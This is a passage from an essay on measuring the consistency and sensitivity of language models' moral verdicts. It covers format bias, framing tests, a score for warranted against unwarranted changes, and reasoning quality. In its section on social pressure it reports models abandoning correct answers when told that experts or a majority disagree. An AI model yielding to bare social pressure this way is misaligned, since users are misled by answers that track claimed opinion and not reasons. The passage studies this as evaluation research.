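Participants in the debate have so far treated a changed verdict as a sign that the judgment is unstable. Knobe rejects this interpretation of the disease case, and *Conflicting Intuitions* (Knobe 2026) extends his account to many long-running philosophical disputes. He argues that one person often has intuitions supporting both answers, and that a separate process selects the answer the person gives.

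Knobe's main example is a town that bans making music at home after midnight within 50 feet of another person. A woman comes home late and sings to herself, almost inaudibly. She has broken the rule as written but hasn't disturbed anyone, which is what the rule was meant to prevent. Knobe reports an intuition that she violated the rule and another that she didn't. If other people share both intuitions, an even split in their answers doesn't show that half of them see the case one way and half the other.

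A forced choice can't reveal this kind of conflict, so Knobe looks for studies that let people express both intuitions. In one, a ship's owner gradually replaces its planks and later builds a second ship from the old ones. When participants had to say which ship was the original, they were split. When Vilius Dranseika added the option that it makes sense to call either one the original, most participants chose it. In another study, people rated statements expressing two opposed views about free will, and most agreed with both.

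People who agreed more with one of those views also tended to agree more with the other. That fits Knobe's account, but people who tend to agree with whatever they read would produce the same pattern. He calls the evidence indirect and inconclusive, and limits his claim to questions philosophers have long debated. For trolley cases, he relies mainly on psychological theories in which one process evaluates the outcome and another evaluates the act itself.

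Conflicting intuitions can't both be right, so Knobe's account doesn't remove the error that Sinnott-Armstrong points to. But it does change what might help, because averaging several judgments can reduce random variation, while someone with two firm but incompatible intuitions needs a reason to give one of them up.

### Three patterns in a model's answers

A model could call turning the trolley permissible in 50% of its answers for different reasons. It might be choosing at random. It might always answer "no", whether the question is "Is it permissible?" or "Is it wrong?" Or it might always accept the act under "save" wording and condemn it under "kill" wording.

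| Test | Random flipping | Steady bias towards "no" | Two firm but incompatible verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same question | Verdict varies | Verdict stays the same | Verdict stays the same |
| Swap the meanings of "yes" and "no" | Both verdicts remain common | Verdict reverses | Verdict stays the same |
| Change "save" to "kill" | Both verdicts remain common | Answer stays "no" | Verdict reverses |
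| Ask for a course of action in free text | Choice still varies | Bias towards the word has no effect | Choice still depends on the description |

A model that resembles people as Knobe describes them should produce the last column. But so could a model with no view of its own, if any hint could sway it. To distinguish the two, a researcher can add details with no moral content, such as the weather. A suggestible model would react to many of these, whereas one with conflicting leanings should react mainly to wording that emphasises one of the competing considerations, such as the five lives or the killing.

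The researcher can also show the model both versions together and ask whether they could deserve different verdicts. If the model gave them opposite verdicts but answers no, it has contradicted itself. If it answers yes, its answers conflict with the researcher's view of which differences matter morally.

Ratings can also help if researchers report them separately. Huang's stance score is zero for a model that rates both making and refusing a sacrifice at 8 out of 10, and also for a model that rates both at 2, even though the first model rates both choices as acceptable and the second rates neither as acceptable.

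### What a changed verdict can mean

A model may have no settled view. When Llama 3.1 70B had to choose between sparing a man and sparing a woman, its answers changed with the format about as often as random answers would. If the model has no preference, asking the question in a better way would not uncover one.

Alternatively, the model may have a view, but the answer format distorts it. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered yes-no questions without reasoning, it said "no" to nearly all of them, but it took sides when it answered in its own words. The way a question is asked can also change how people rank acts morally. *Moral preference reversals* reports six studies with 719 people in all. When people rated two acts separately, they judged it worse to kill one person directly to save many than to kill one indirectly to save a few. The ranking reversed when they evaluated the acts together. It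 isn't obvious which format, if either, shows what people really think.

The model may also have responded to a real moral difference that the experimenter wrongly called irrelevant. For example, replacing "permissible" with "should" changes the moral question. Horne and Livengood argued that order effects can also have a legitimate source, because a second case may teach the judge something about the first. Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance* discusses a study in which framing did not affect people's intuitions about which details are morally relevant. But people disagreed about what was relevant, so an experimenter can't assume that every judge considers the same details irrelevant.

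These explanations can all be true of the same model. It may have no preference between a man and a woman, a clear preference for saving five people over one, and a bias towards "no" that affects its answers to both questions.

### When the verdict ought to change

A judge that always says "no" has a flip rate of zero. A judge with a real moral view can also be consistently wrong. For example, a model that always sides with employers against employees will pass every test of option order and wording, as long as it recognises who the employer is.

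Demaree-Cotton's figures have the same limitation. Suppose that 20 of 100 people would change their verdict between two equivalent versions of a case. If the same verdict is correct for both versions, each of those 20 people is wrong about one of them, so at least 20 of the 200 possible verdicts are mistaken. The other 80 people would be consistent, but they may be right both times or wrong both times, so the true error rate could be much higher than 10%.

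Researchers therefore need to combine tests in which the verdict should stay the same with tests in which it should change. If the workman on the side track in Switch steps clear, turning the trolley kills nobody, and a judge who condemned it because of his death should now accept it. A simple score is

*D* = share of verdicts that change when they should − share that change when they should not.

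A judge that changes 80% of the verdicts it should change and 10% of those it shouldn't scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. A judge that always says "no" scores 0 − 0 = 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The score counts changes in either direction, so the researcher has to check separately that the warranted changes go in the right one.

Schröder and colleagues' altered scenarios were a test of this kind, and GPT-4o-mini mostly failed it by rating the new scenarios like the old ones. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas about breaking a moral rule. In one, killing a gang's leader is the only way to save hostages. They added up to three variations of each dilemma, which spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with people close to the agent,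 such as family.

Each model judged every version 60 times, in three question formats and two option orders, so that format biases would largely cancel out. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The size of the shift didn't depend on how willing a model had been on the original dilemmas, so a model that looks strict on those can respond to context as much as a more permissive one.

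Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. People's judgments shifted by 12.2 points when the victims were close to the agent, 10.5 when the description was emotional and 8.3 when it spelled out the benefits. Most models responded most strongly to the benefits. Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift on the same dilemmas as people, but with only 20 dilemmas, the correlations between the models' shifts and people's are imprecise.

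It is debatable whether these shifts show good judgment. Many people think that we owe more to our families than to strangers, but a strict impartialist would deny that this makes it more acceptable to kill someone. Spelling out a benefit that the reader could already infer, or describing the victims' screams, adds little to the facts. Other researchers might call the same shifts framing effects, so a shift of 10 points may count as sensitivity in this study and as bias in another, depending on which details the researchers consider relevant. Cases like the workman who steps clear make better partner tests, because hardly anyone would dispute that the verdict should change.

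### Pressure towards the right answer and away from it

Social pressure allows a similar comparison. A model that never changes its answer when users object will ignore good corrections as well as bad ones. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, told nine models that experts or a majority favoured one of two answers, without giving any reason. Sometimes the favoured answer matched the benchmark's answer key, and sometimes it didn't. They collected 972,000 responses under pressure to factual and moral questions. These are the averages for the strongest wording:

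| | Factual questions | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before any pressure | 69.1% | 50.3% |
| Wrong answers corrected under helpful pressure | 40.2% | 36.8% |
| Right answers abandoned under misleading pressure | 31.8% | 37.1% |
| Average of the nine models' ratios of helpful to harmful change | 1.58 | 1.04 |

Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can partly distinguish good pressure from bad on factual questions but are "direction-blind" on moral ones. The first row makes this conclusion doubtful, because 50.3% is about what a model would score by guessing between two answers. If a coin toss had decided the answer key, about half of the model's answers would count as right and half as wrong, regardless of their content. Pressure to abandon right answers would then work as well as pressure to abandon wrong ones, and the ratio would be close to 1 however good the model's moral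 judgment was.

Even GPT-4o, the most accurate of the nine models on factual questions, matched the answer key on only 48.6% of the moral questions. The low score might reflect poor moral judgment, or flaws in the reformatted questions or their answer key. A fairer test would use moral questions that the models answer well above chance without pressure.

The study does show that unsupported claims about what others think can change many moral answers. Asking the models to reason briefly raised their compliance with both helpful and misleading pressure to about 51%. Telling them to judge independently lowered it to 17.2% for helpful pressure and 16.3% for misleading pressure. That instruction would look successful to a researcher who measured only resistance to misleading pressure, but it blocked helpful changes about as much. Bare endorsements can't test whether a model responds to reasons,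 but adding a sound argument to some messages and a bad one to others would.

### Right verdicts for the right reasons

A model can do well on both kinds of test by learning which answers usually go with which stories. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026), writing in *Nature*, distinguish moral performance, giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. They argue that competence matters for predicting what a model will do. A model that condemns lying only because stories about lies usually end in blame may misjudge an unusual lie.

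The team describes three obstacles to testing models for moral competence. Models may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Moral decisions depend on many considerations, some relevant and some not. And moral views differ between cultures and areas of life. Joshua May, a co-author, gave the UAB Reporter (2026) an example of the second obstacle. Deceiving your spouse is usually wrong, though not if you are planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. The team recommends varying both relevant and irrelevant details, using questions the models haven't seen before and repeating them in different formats. May said in April 2026 that he did not think current models were morally competent, but that future ones might be.

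In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) argue that researchers should judge a model's reasoning as well as its verdicts. They surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025 that tested models' moral abilities. Three quarters compared the models' judgments with some standard answer, and 41% tested consistency. About half asked for justifications and 39% assessed the quality of the reasoning, but none tested whether a model's stated reasons were the ones behind its verdict.

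Matched pairs could help test whether a model's stated reasons determine its verdicts. Suppose a model condemns Push because the man has not agreed to die. The researcher can then present a version in which he has volunteered. If the model condemns the shove just as firmly and now gives a different reason, his lack of consent probably didn't determine its first verdict. One such result isn't conclusive, since a judge can have several sufficient reasons and mention only one. That explanation becomes less plausible if the stated reasons fail to predict the verdicts over many cases.

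Vignettes also barely test whether a model can notice which facts matter morally. A trolley vignette states that lives are at stake and what the options are, but someone asking for advice may describe a family quarrel at length without noticing the fact that matters most. Snoswell and colleagues found that nearly all the studies gave models cases in which the researchers had already picked out the relevant features.

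### How much variation is acceptable

Snoswell and colleagues also question the use of standard answers. They draw on the philosopher John Rawls's view that reasonable people can disagree about many moral problems, and conclude that models should be reasonable rather than match one correct verdict. On their account, a reasonable judge reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats morally similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes.

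Moral pluralism permits two models to disagree about Switch, and it permits one model to give different advice to users with different values. A user who believes that she must never break a promise and one who cares only about the consequences may reasonably receive different answers about the same promise. But pluralism does not justify a verdict that changes because "permissible" moved from first to second place in a list, since the order of the options is morally irrelevant on any reasonable view.

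Random variation on a hard dilemma is harder to interpret. If a model answers "permissible" half the time and "wrong" the other half, each answer may be acceptable. But each user sees only one of them and may not learn that the question is disputed. A model could instead consistently explain the disagreement or consistently say that both options are permissible.
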